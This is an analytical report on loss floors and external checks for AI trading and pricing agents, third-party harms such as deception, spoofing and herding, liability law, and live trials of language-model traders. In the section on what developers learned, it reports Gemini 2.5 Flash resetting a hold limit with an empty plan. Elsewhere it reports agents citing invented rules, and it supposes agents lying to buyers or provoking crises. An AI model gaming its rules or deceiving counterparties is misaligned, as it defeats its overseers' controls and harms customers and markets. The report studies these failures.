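Online advertising suits these methods unusually well because it has three features that trading often lacks. The advertiser sets a budget that the agent can't exceed, thousands of campaigns run side by side, and results arrive within a day.

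Wu and colleagues assume that average payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that results far from the average are extremely rare. A price trial roughly fits these assumptions, because a shop's revenue can't fall below zero. Leverage, the size of a position relative to the money that backs it, removes that lower limit. If an agent with $10,000 buys $50,000 of shares, a 20% fall wipes out its money and a 30% fall leaves its owner $5,000 in debt. Zhu and Kveton's method also fails if an option can lose money, because sending more customers to a rarely used option may lose more than the allowance.

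Rare, very large losses are a problem even for an agent that trades without borrowed money. Suppose a strategy gains $1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $2,000 on the other. On average it loses about $1 a day, but there is a 90% chance that the first 100 days will all be gains. An agent that estimates its risk from those days will consider the strategy safe.

The usual reply is to design trades so that the largest possible loss is known in advance. An agent that buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than it paid, so the floor test can count the whole purchase price as a possible loss. This works but permits only small trades. An order to sell once the price drops to a set level protects less, because in a fast fall the shares may sell for far less than that level.

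The baseline can also change. Suppose demand drops and the usual price brings in only 15 a day. An agent that still counts the baseline as 25 falls behind the floor by 8.75 a day even if it tries nothing new. Its saved allowance of 125 runs out after two weeks, and it then has to keep charging the old price when it has most reason to look for a better one. Cheng's method estimates the baseline's earnings, but it also assumes that the underlying pattern stays the same. A platform can solve this by keeping some randomly chosen customers on the old policy and comparing results day by day, but a single trading account has no such comparison group.

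For many traders the obvious baseline is to hold cash, which earns nothing, so an agent allowed to give up 5% of the baseline's earnings could never explore. If the baseline is $10,000 in government bills earning 4% a year, the allowance is $20 a year. Riou and colleagues reject conservative bandits for problems like an investor's because the method needs a safe option that keeps adding to the budget, and many real problems don't offer one. Cheng's answer is a reserve, in effect a loss budget that the deployer gives the agent at the start. With a reserve of 23.75, the seller in the example could make its first blind trial on day one. The mathematics doesn't determine how large the reserve should be.

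Slow feedback slows learning more than it weakens the guarantee. A lender may wait two years to find out whether a new interest rate attracted people who don't repay. The agent can stay safe by assuming that every open trial will end as badly as possible. But a seller with an allowance of 125 could then have only five blind trials open at once, or about 20 a year if each took three months to resolve.

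Rivals who react are a harder problem because they can change the baseline. Suppose the seller tries a price of 4 for one day, and the shop across the road responds by cutting its own price for months. The agent records a cost of 1 for the trial, but if the usual price now brings in 20 a day instead of 25, the real cost is 5 a day for as long as the rival's cut lasts. Rashid and colleagues suggest that established advertisers on advertising platforms may respond to heavy exploration by bidding low for a while, so that newcomers win, perform poorly and lose their high scores.

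Wu and colleagues also have a version for hostile opponents, who can set the payoff of every alternative to the baseline anywhere between 0 and 1. The floor then holds for actual earnings, but the extra regret grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α, so halving α quadruples it. The baseline must still earn a fixed amount, and a price war breaks that condition. Golrezaei and Sahoo's bids work against any rival because each auction caps what the firm can pay. They don't help an agent that buys shares to resell, because it doesn't know what the shares will be worth.

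### What a guarantee can mean for a language model

A language model that sets prices or trades doesn't keep ranges of plausible payoffs or follow a fixed rule about when to explore. Telling it to stay above a floor may influence it but doesn't guarantee that it will. The proofs by Cheng and by Li and colleagues hold however the agent comes up with its proposals, so a separate program could test each price the model suggests against the floor and charge the usual price if it fails. The guarantee would still hold if the model were replaced with a newer one.

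The separate program must describe each action in numbers and estimate what it will earn. This is feasible for setting the price of a mug, but much less so for an email that offers a supplier exclusive rights, where the program would have to refuse to send it or count everything at stake as lost. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) compares several kinds of conservative learning and finds that they differ in what the floor means and what the agent can observe, so a deployer has to check the assumptions before using such a program with a new agent. The test also does not make the model explore, since a model that suggests the usual price every day will always pass.

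A check that counted gifts as total losses would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer if it had read the wallet balance directly instead of relying on the agent's mistaken figure.

*A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system in commercial use that comes close to this arrangement but has no mathematical floor. A language model, GLM-5.1, uses a record of earlier experiments to design changes to a recommendation service. Fixed rules check each proposal, and human experts can block it if it endangers the system, but they don't judge whether it will be worthwhile. A live test on customers determines that, and if the results cross a warning limit, the model tries a different change.

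## The case for counting what other people lose

An earnings floor protects only the deployer. Customers, rivals and other traders can lose a lot of money when an agent experiments, even if its earnings stay well above the floor. Critics who make this point want to cap the losses an agent may cause other people, whatever it earns for its owner.

### What a loss cap doesn't count

On curve A, where q = 10 − p, a day at a price of 4 or 6 brings in 24, compared with 25 at the usual price of 5. An earnings floor of 23.75 allows both trials, although lowering the price helps buyers and raising it hurts them. Economists measure buyers' gain as consumer surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. On this curve it is (10 − p)²/2 a day, which is 18 at a price of 4, 12.5 at 5 and 8 at 6. Compared with the usual price, buyers therefore gain 5.5 a day from the price cut and lose 4.5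 from the price rise.

Some trials that hurt buyers even increase the agent's budget for losses on later trials. Suppose the agent falsely claims that the product has passed a safety test, and sells 8 units a day instead of 5 at the usual price, which raises revenue to 40. Each day of false advertising adds 16.25 to that budget, compared with 1.25 for an ordinary day.

The argument against relying on a loss cap runs as follows:

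1. A trial in a live market can cost other people money.
2. An agent that learns from its deployer's profits ignores those costs, or counts them as gains.
3. A cap on the deployer's losses looks at the same profits, so it never stops a trial that makes the deployer money.
4. Some of the people who lose had no fair chance to avoid the loss, and they can't get the money back.
5. Nobody should be free to impose losses of that kind in order to learn.

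If all five premises hold, the deployer needs limits on harm to others as well as a cap on its own losses.

Deployers bear some of the harm themselves, because cheated customers ask for refunds and stay away, which eventually lowers profits. But an agent that judges a trial by one week's sales won't count the loss of a customer who leaves in the second month, and a trader on an anonymous exchange has no returning customers to lose. Developers also train language models to be honest, so a model may refuse to lie even when lying would raise profits. Experiments are needed to show how well that training holds up when an agent has a profit target. Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise.

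### The reply from ordinary competition

When a shop cuts its prices, the shop across the road may lose half its customers. The second shop had no say and can't recover the money, yet hardly anyone thinks the first shop owes it compensation. Economists call a loss that reaches someone only through prices a pecuniary externality, and they usually leave it out of social costs because other people gain what the loser loses. Similarly, when a trader sells too cheaply to someone with better judgement, the buyer gains what the trader loses, and both chose to trade. A rule that made deployers pay for every such loss would discourage price cuts and well-informed trading, which provide much of the benefit of markets.

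This reply works for a large share of the losses, including most of those a single shop could cause by charging 6 for a day, because buyers who find that price too high can go elsewhere.

Buyers can't avoid a high price by switching sellers if every seller charges it. Suppose competition had held the price at 3, and the sellers' agents all learn to keep it at 5. The sellers' combined earnings rise by 4 a day, from 21 to 25, while consumer surplus falls by 12, from 24.5 to 12.5. Nobody gains the other 8, because people who would have bought at 3 now buy less or go without. Experiments and data from real markets bear on whether learning agents do this.

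Deception also remains a harm, because people who agree to a trade haven't agreed to be lied to about it. Market manipulation is still a harm too. An agent might find by trial that the price moves in its favour whenever it places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them. This practice is called spoofing, and US law forbids it. A cap on the agent's losses wouldn't prevent it, because the agent loses nothing on a cancelled order.

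Borrowing can shift losses to other people too. If a leveraged trade leaves the deployer owing more than it can pay, the broker loses the difference. This makes bad bets attractive to the deployer. A bet that wins $20,000 or loses $30,000 with equal probability loses $5,000 on average, but a deployer that has only $10,000 and walks away from the rest of the debt gains $5,000 on average.

### When many agents make the same mistake

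People who never dealt with an agent can lose as well, if many agents act alike. Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge how much of a share to buy or sell, typically by $1,000. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the agents' combined error is typically about $32,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it is about $500,000. In general, the standard deviation of the total for n agents is

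σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of each agent's error and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With many agents, even a modest correlation matters more than the size of each agent's error.

Agents built on the same few language models could easily make correlated errors. Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that agents with similar training data, or similar responses to market signals, may herd into the same trades and amplify market stress. The SEC's chairman had already acknowledged in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026) that errors could spread alarmingly fast if many firms adopted the same tools.

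The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and to act alike in a crisis. It also suggested that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, in which case everyone else would bear the losses from its exploration. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, had named correlated trading as a risk of AI in November 2024. In March 2025 IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, pointed to financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. The IMF has suggested reviewing circuit breakers, the automatic halts that follow sharp price moves.

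These are mostly warnings about what could happen. Traders also herded before AI agents existed. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a blog post by elmerdata.ai (2026), describes the automated selling that worsened the crash of 1987 and the funds that sold similar holdings together in August 2007. Copies of one model may also trade differently, because their owners give them different instructions, data and amounts of money. Trading records can show how much they actually herd.

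Loss caps can make herding worse. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold $10,000 of a small company's shares and must sell them all if the price falls by 5%. One agent's sale would hardly move the price, but a 5% fall triggers nearly $10 million of sales at once. Those sales push the price down further, so everyone else who owns the shares loses money too.

One remedy would be to certify AI agents before they make market decisions. European trading venues already require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading. Testing AI agents one at a time would miss the main danger, because a thousand copies could each pass and then all sell on the same afternoon. The certifier would have to test many agents together, with realistic differences in their instructions. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model, though an agent that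 learns from its trades may change without an update.

### When a mistaken trade stands

Courts and exchanges usually hold traders to their trades, even those that software made by mistake. US share exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if a term such as its price or size was obviously wrong. A party normally has to ask within 30 minutes. In the main trading session, the price must also differ from the market's by at least 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for those above that. Price bands now prevent most trades that far from the market, and since 2022 the exchanges have generally let trades within the bands stand.

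These rules offer little help to the owner of an agent that misreads its instructions. If it buys 10,000 shares instead of 100 at the market price of $20, it spends $200,000 instead of $2,000, but the price is normal. The seller may have spent the proceeds by the time anyone notices. Any threshold also excludes people who fall just short of it. After the sudden crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before it, so someone who had sold at half price got nothing back.

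An exchange that hasn't reserved the right to cancel trades may have to pay if it cancels them. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange that also placed most of the standing orders on its own platform, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program lost its connection to outside prices and stopped placing new orders, and six days later few orders were left.

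The platform used those few orders to value positions that customers had taken with borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency. Its software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. Eventually the best offer was from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether when it found too few orders to calculate one. The fallback was about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins, compared with about 12 bitcoins at the market rate.

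Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the entries in its records. Like Bithumb, it had the technical power to do this. But under its terms a filled order was irreversible, and the court held by four judges to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The majority rejected a further claim for breach of trust. The amount of damages remained to be decided. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoins themselves, because their price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

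Quoine had argued that the trades were void because the two customers had bought by mistake. The majority judged what B2C2 knew of any mistake by what its programmer knew, because the software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They considered his knowledge up to the moment of the trades, in case he had discovered a problem and let the software run on. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software working and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The trial judge called this "opportunistic" but not sinister, and the majority agreed. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) contrasts the majority's approach with that of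 the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, who gave more weight to what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing such prices.

The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent that learns. Suppose an agent discovers that quoting absurd prices in thin markets occasionally brings in a fortune, and starts doing it more often. No programmer chose those prices, so the code may not reveal any guilty intention. A deployer who noticed the pattern and kept the agent running to profit from it could still lose the money, as could one who deliberately looked away, because the court treats that as knowledge. But a merely careless deployer has a better chance of keeping the money, so a rule based on knowledge gives deployers little reason to study what their agents have learned.

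### Who answers for a customer's agent

The question has become more pressing since brokers began giving AI agents access to ordinary customers' accounts. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Public began on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June.

Finder reports that under Robinhood's terms, customers accept all risk for their agents' trades, and the company does not control, supervise or audit the agents. Public makes customers solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy suits them and for checking the instructions before the agent starts. SoFi's tool, Composer, treats the customer as the final decision-maker on every trade.

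Some of the brokers' safeguards are still useful. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, which would have helped Lobstar Wilde's owner more than any instruction. It also notifies the customer of every trade, and its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, which would at least help establish the cause of a loss. But these measures mainly limit or explain the customer's own losses and do little for whoever is on the other side of the trades.

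In their letter of 23 June, Foster, Sherman and other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC 13 questions, including whether a broker's duties shrink when the customer connects someone else's agent, what liability the agent's developer bears, and when a developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information.

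The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. As of 13 August, elmerdata.ai had found no public reply, and none seems to have appeared by early December. Its post adds that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never, so the lack of a public reply may mean little.

The closest thing to an answer is in remarks Atkins made in May, before the letter. He said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. The law firm Debevoise had likewise warned in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that brokers and advisers who use agents without meaningful human oversight face significant risk under existing rules. Responsibility is clear enough when a broker runs its own agent, but it is much less clear who has "deployed" an agent when one company builds it, the customer connects it and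 the broker carries out its orders. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) says the SEC may decide case by case who counts as the adviser, through enforcement actions that could take years of litigation.

In January 2026, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, listed agents that devise strategies and execute trades among the types it was observing, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, and invited firms to comment. Its oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December, suggests safeguards that include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. A firm that followed the last suggestion would deny its own agents the access that some brokers now sell to customers. These are suggested practices for firms and don't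 settle who pays when a customer's agent goes wrong.

Regulatory uncertainty also hurts cautious firms. US Senator Warner (2026) told the Treasury in June that the lack of regulatory clarity about AI agents stifles innovation and puts customers at risk. Other traders are in a weaker legal position than the customer who owns the agent, because they have no contract with its developer and much of the law on fraud and manipulation depends on what a person knew or intended.

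### The facts in dispute

People who favour live learning, people who would test first and people who want to count other people's losses disagree on four questions of fact. The first is whether agents learn from live losses. If they don't, the losses yield little information and the case for exploring mostly fails, unless developers use the results to improve the agent. The second is whether hard limits, meaning restrictions that software outside the model enforces, hold reliably. Small live trials are easier to defend if they do, but limits that fail under pressure leave the deployer exposed to ruin. The third is whether simulations and paper trading predict live results well. If they do, there is little reason to learn at a counterparty's expense, but poor predictions would make some live testing hard to avoid. The fourth is whether learning agents raise prices or deceive buyers. If they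 do, even an effective cap on the deployer's losses is not enough. If they rarely do, ordinary competition explains most of what other people lose.

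## What trading agents did with real money

Since October 2025, several companies have given language models real money to trade with and published the results. Most of the accounts lost money, so the trials are a good test of whether agents or their developers learn from live losses.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies on the exchange Hyperliquid for 17 days. They traded perpetual futures with leverage of up to 20 times. These contracts let a trader bet on a coin's price rising or falling without owning the coin. The models traded without human intervention. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, some technical indicators and the state of its account, and replied with an order or a decision to wait.

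Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. The other four models lost heavily, though reports differ on how much. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports losses of 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63% for GPT-5, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the same figure for GPT-5. Balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, imply losses of 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for GPT-5. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their combined $60,000.

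Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* follows one trade from start to finish. On 19 October, Claude had about $10,260 in its account and bought bitcoin futures worth about $67,000. It planned to sell if the price rose by 2.8% or fell by 1.5%. The exchange would have liquidated the position after a fall of less than 4%, closing it by force because losses had used up most of the money behind it. Claude reviewed the position 443 times in nearly 16 hours and kept to its plan until the price reached the target and the trade made about $1,800. Two weeks later, the account had lost at least 31% of its starting money.

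The next round, called Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that, according to 新浪网, track the prices of US technology shares such as Tesla and Nvidia. Each model entered four contests and started each one with $10,000, so $320,000 was at stake in total. One contest had no special rules, one required strict stop-losses, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one relaxed the limit on leverage.

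Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money, roughly $107,000 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The best result was a 35% gain by Grok 4.20 in the contest where models could see their rivals' results. Grok made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, with the same instructions, made 1,418. Qwen had won the first season with only 43 trades, so a model's trading habits can change sharply between seasons.

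Season 2 had still not started by late November 2026, so Alpha Arena's published results all come from 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones. For Season 2, Nof1 plans to let agents search the web and reason for longer, and to test a model of its own.

### How long a trial has to run

Even a 22% gain in 17 days is weak evidence of skill. Investors usually start judging a trading record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe asset, such as government bills, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. A strategy that beats bills by an average of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers.

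To check whether luck could explain such a record, a statistician divides the average extra return by its standard error, the distance by which chance typically shifts an average. The result is the t-statistic, and by convention a value of about 2 counts as reasonable evidence that the true average is above zero. After T years, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by √T, so

t = S√T

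where S is the annual Sharpe ratio. For the strategy in the example, the standard error after four years is 10% divided by 2, or 5%, and t is 10 divided by 5, or 2. Four years is only the point at which the expected value reaches 2. Chance moves the measured value up or down, so the strategy has about an even chance of passing the test by then. It would need about eight years for a four-in-five chance.

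The table shows what shorter trials can establish, assuming that returns are independent from day to day and roughly follow a bell curve.

| Length of trial | Expected t-statistic if the Sharpe ratio is 1 | Chance that this good strategy trails government bills | Sharpe ratio needed for an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 0.2 | 41% | 9.3 |
| 57 days | 0.4 | 35% | 5.1 |
| 1 year | 1 | 16% | 2 |
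| 4 years | 2 | 2% | 1 |

Trading more often does not automatically shorten the wait. An account's average growth depends only on its first and last balances, however often the agent checked the market in between. Many independent bets would raise the Sharpe ratio, but bets on six cryptocurrencies in the same fortnight are far from independent because the coins tend to rise and fall together.

With several contestants, it is also more likely that at least one will do well by luck. Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated a trader that bought and sold the same coins at random with similar leverage. It did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. With six such traders and independent results, the chance that at least one would do that well is 47%. Soon after Ross ran the simulation, the market turned and most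 of the gains disappeared.

Poor results can be easier to establish than skill, because an agent pays trading costs on every order whether it is lucky or not. If the 32 results in Season 1.5 had been independent, fair coin tosses, the chance of six or fewer profits would have been about 1 in 3,700. But they came from eight models trading a handful of related shares in the same two weeks, so a bad fortnight for technology shares could explain many of the losses.

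The blog Flat Circle's comparison of 11 trading contests is more informative because it covers different markets. According to ThinkAdvisor, at least one model made a profit in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. Azhang concludes that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated system around them. He has a commercial reason to say this, because Nof1 plans to sell such a system, but his contests support the first half of the claim.

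### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange of this kind, for 57 days from 12 January 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. Hard limits prevented them from borrowing or putting more than 15% of an account into any one market.

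All six models lost money, about $14,400 in total. GLM-4.7 lost 16%, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.2 about 20% each, Claude Opus 4.5 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast about 31% each. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of settled bets were on the weather, so the trial mostly measured how well the models could forecast temperatures and how much they paid to bet on them. Models that searched the web more did not do better.

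The limits kept every account solvent, but they did not prevent large losses in a single day. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, after 17 days of good forecasts. On 11 February it lost 9% of its account in about five hours, when several related bets failed together. The 15% limit applied to each market separately, so it did not restrict the total staked on related bets in different markets.

This trial came closer than Alpha Arena to testing whether agents learn from losses. In Alpha Arena's first season, the agents could see their open positions and total return but had no record of their past decisions. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents recent results before every decision, along with a list of losing patterns to avoid and winning patterns to repeat. The accounts lost an average of 13.8% in the first 34 days and about 12% of the remaining money in the next 23, a slightly faster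 rate. The feedback didn't make the agents profitable, but no group traded without it, so we can't tell whether it helped a little, did harm or had no effect.

From 9 February, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could search for markets instead of choosing from a fixed list. Over four weeks they lost only 1.1% on average. They may have found better bets or more favourable prices, but some also traded very little, with one making no trades and another making 18. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models, but only for three days and with pretend money.

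### 3,505 agents in one market

The trial with the most agents ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. DX Research Group, a company that builds trading agents, let 3,505 people each put real ether into a "vault", an account run by one agent. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked. Barton and colleagues also built the system, so they have unusually detailed records and a stake in the conclusions.

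Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, to trade 12 newly created memecoins. Owners set five sliders, including ones for risk and trading activity, and could write a strategy in ordinary language, but only the agent could make normal trades. About every five minutes, it chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so a token's price had to rise by nearly 5% before an agent could sell it at a profit.

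Hard limits restricted trade size, slippage and which tokens the agents could trade. The agents could not withdraw money or change their own settings. Of the transactions that passed these checks, 99.9% went through. The software therefore carried out valid orders reliably, but this rate does not measure whether the orders were good.

Only 16.2% of vaults ended in profit. A second paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the median vault returned 0.49 times the money invested. Yet owners together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. Either the worst losses fell on small vaults, or a few winners took much of what the others lost. Only agents could trade in this market, so one agent's gain came largely from other agents, and fees reduced what was left for all of them. The average vault was therefore likely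 to lose money however good the model was, which makes the 16.2% weaker evidence about the model's ability than it seems.

The trial also provides evidence of the herding that regulators have warned about. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults, or 45%, bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents could not message each other, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase increased the trading volume and recent price gain that the next agent saw. In another episode, agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

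Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because ten is not far above the normal rate. If half of the roughly 300,000 recorded actions were sales, spread evenly over 12 tokens and 21 days, each token would have been sold about four times every ten minutes. Better evidence is that the vaults' holdings grew more alike. Of the tokens held by at least one of two vaults, the average share held by both rose from 30% to 47%.

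The agents did not always trade in the same direction. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Different slider settings, strategies and existing holdings were enough to make copies of the same model disagree. It is unclear how much of the herding came from using a single model, because there was no comparison group of agents running different models, and human traders also rush into memecoins.

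### Leverage of 5 in calm and wild markets

DX Research Group started a second fleet in June 2026, this time trading perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. By 15 August, users had created more than 500 agents, and about 100 were active at any time. Most traded $10,000 of pretend money at live prices, without some of the costs of real trading. Only six users traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. The fleet is therefore better evidence about how agents behave than about how much they would lose with real money.

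Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their round trips (positions opened and then closed), while a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders made money on 50%. That sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. The comparison also covered only 353 round trips by agents, many of them exposed to the same price moves. Barton and colleagues warn that treating positions as independent makes their error ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the 95% range around the agents' 41% runs from about 28% to 54%, which includes the ordinary traders' 50%.

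Other figures support the same conclusion, though. Only 15% of the agents active that week were in profit, compared with 53% of the ordinary traders. No user was in profit when the company checked on 12 July. By 26 July the agents had lost a total of $217,000, nearly all of it presumably pretend money. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000.

The agents' clearest fault was that they generally did not use less leverage when prices were more volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving before the agent entered. The standard deviation of hourly price changes was 0.31% in the calmest group and 1.75% in the most volatile, but median leverage was 5 in all six. At that leverage, an adverse price move of 0.31% costs about 1.5% of the money behind the position, and one of 1.75% costs nearly 9%. The share of positions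 that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

Leverage mostly depended on what the user set up. It rose with the risk slider and closely followed any figure that users named in their written strategies. Agents that followed recent price trends and had their trading frequency set to the maximum held about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, against 1.4% for all other agents. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Users chose their own settings, so people who wanted to gamble may have picked this combination, and lowering the frequency slider alone might not have removed the danger.

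The company tried to make the agents more careful by having them calculate and state their liquidation distance before trading. This is how far the price can move against a position before the exchange closes it. Agents stated the distance in 45% of entries but chose the same position sizes. Those that stated it were liquidated more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2% for those that didn't.

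There are two likely reasons this failed. First, the distance follows from the leverage, which came mainly from the user's settings, so the agent was calculating the consequence of a choice it was not reconsidering. Second, Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade, which would explain the higher liquidation rate even if the calculation did no harm.

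The distance to liquidation is also hard to use on its own, because at leverage of 5 it is about 20% for every coin, however volatile. If price changes are independent from hour to hour, their typical size grows with the square root of time. A typical move would then reach 20% after about five and a half days in the most volatile group of coins, and after nearly six months in the least volatile. To account for this difference in risk, an agent would need to compare the distance with the coin's volatility and reduce its leverage accordingly.

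Newer models may not solve the problem. In June, the company replayed 416 recorded situations from the fleet with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The situations came from only seven days, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. Claude was more consistent. When the researchers made the models choose a trade and repeated each situation three times, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%.

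### What the agents learned

None of these trials shows an agent becoming a better trader through its own losses. The models' weights were fixed, so they could learn only from text such as notes and results. Alpha Arena's first season gave them little of it. The agents on Kalshi had plenty of feedback but kept losing.

In DX Research Group's second fleet, the agents' notes sometimes made things worse. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Others recorded income from funding payments, which traders on opposite sides of a perpetual future make to each other, although the simulated accounts never paid any. Agents that wrote to memory more often earned less, but the notes didn't necessarily cause this, because an agent that is doing badly may have more to write about.

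One measure did improve during the first fleet's live run. The share of trades in which the agent's reasoning included something made up fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks. But when agents decided not to trade, their reasoning included something made up 41% to 54% of the time, throughout the run. The developers changed nothing during the run, but the improvement could have come from changes in the market or in owners' instructions as easily as from learning.

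Users could not learn much from their agents' results either. In the second fleet, an agent's ranking in one period had almost no correlation with its ranking in the next (0.018), so a user who moved money to the most successful agent would have gained nothing on average. Small differences in timing mattered more than most differences a user might notice. Two agents with identical instructions ran 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other made $21.

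### What their developers learned

Nof1 found in test runs that several models read price lists as running from oldest to newest when they ran from newest to oldest, even when a note stated the correct order. Reversing the lists solved the problem. Models also hesitated when the instructions used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing.

In another test, Nof1 told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it could not choose "hold" more than three times in a row. The model got around this rule by issuing a new trading plan that changed nothing, which reset the count, and then holding again.

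In early runs, agents traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 responded by asking for fewer, larger positions and introducing leverage. That reduced the fees but left the accounts much more exposed to a single bad move, as with the $67,000 bitcoin position on a $10,260 account.

DX Research Group revised its agents' instructions 24 times in about three weeks before its first fleet went live. In one test, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The group reduced this to 3% by removing legal-sounding wording, telling agents that past decisions were not precedents, and forbidding invented rules. Moving a statement about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first raised the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%, and many agents would not trade because of the fees.

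A third fault came from a rule that periodically eliminated the weakest token and compensated its holders from a reserve. Agents in a test saw the token's price crash and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding on could have earned them more. After the developers changed the instructions to mention the compensation before the crash, agents invested 78% of their money instead of 43%.

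Almost all of these lessons came from tests before launch, and few required real money. A model that reads a list backwards will also do so in a paper account. Even the herding had appeared earlier, in DX Research Group's simulation of 36,651 agents with play money. Live trading added problems such as orders that failed on Kalshi because nobody would take the other side. It also provided evidence of how people instruct an agent when their own savings are at stake. In the first DX fleet, owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who only asked the agent to do well. Because the instructions weren't assigned at random, the owners who gave specific ones may also have been more experienced traders.

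The company has a commercial interest in its main conclusion, that the software around a model matters more than the model, because it builds that software. It has, however, been open about poor results and has withdrawn three of its own earlier claims, including an apparent trading advantage that came from a timestamp error. Outsiders can check the first fleet's trades on a public blockchain, but the second fleet's raw records are private because they identify users.

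Developers can also train models on records of live trading, so later agents could learn from earlier agents' losses. DX Research Group trained a model on 41,203 recorded decisions from its agents, and the model's error score on the company's own test fell from 119 to 96. This is an early internal result, and the company does not say that the model makes money. Nof1 also hopes to use markets for training. The main obstacle, as 新浪网 points out, is that trial and error with real money costs too much to repeat on the scale of ordinary model training.

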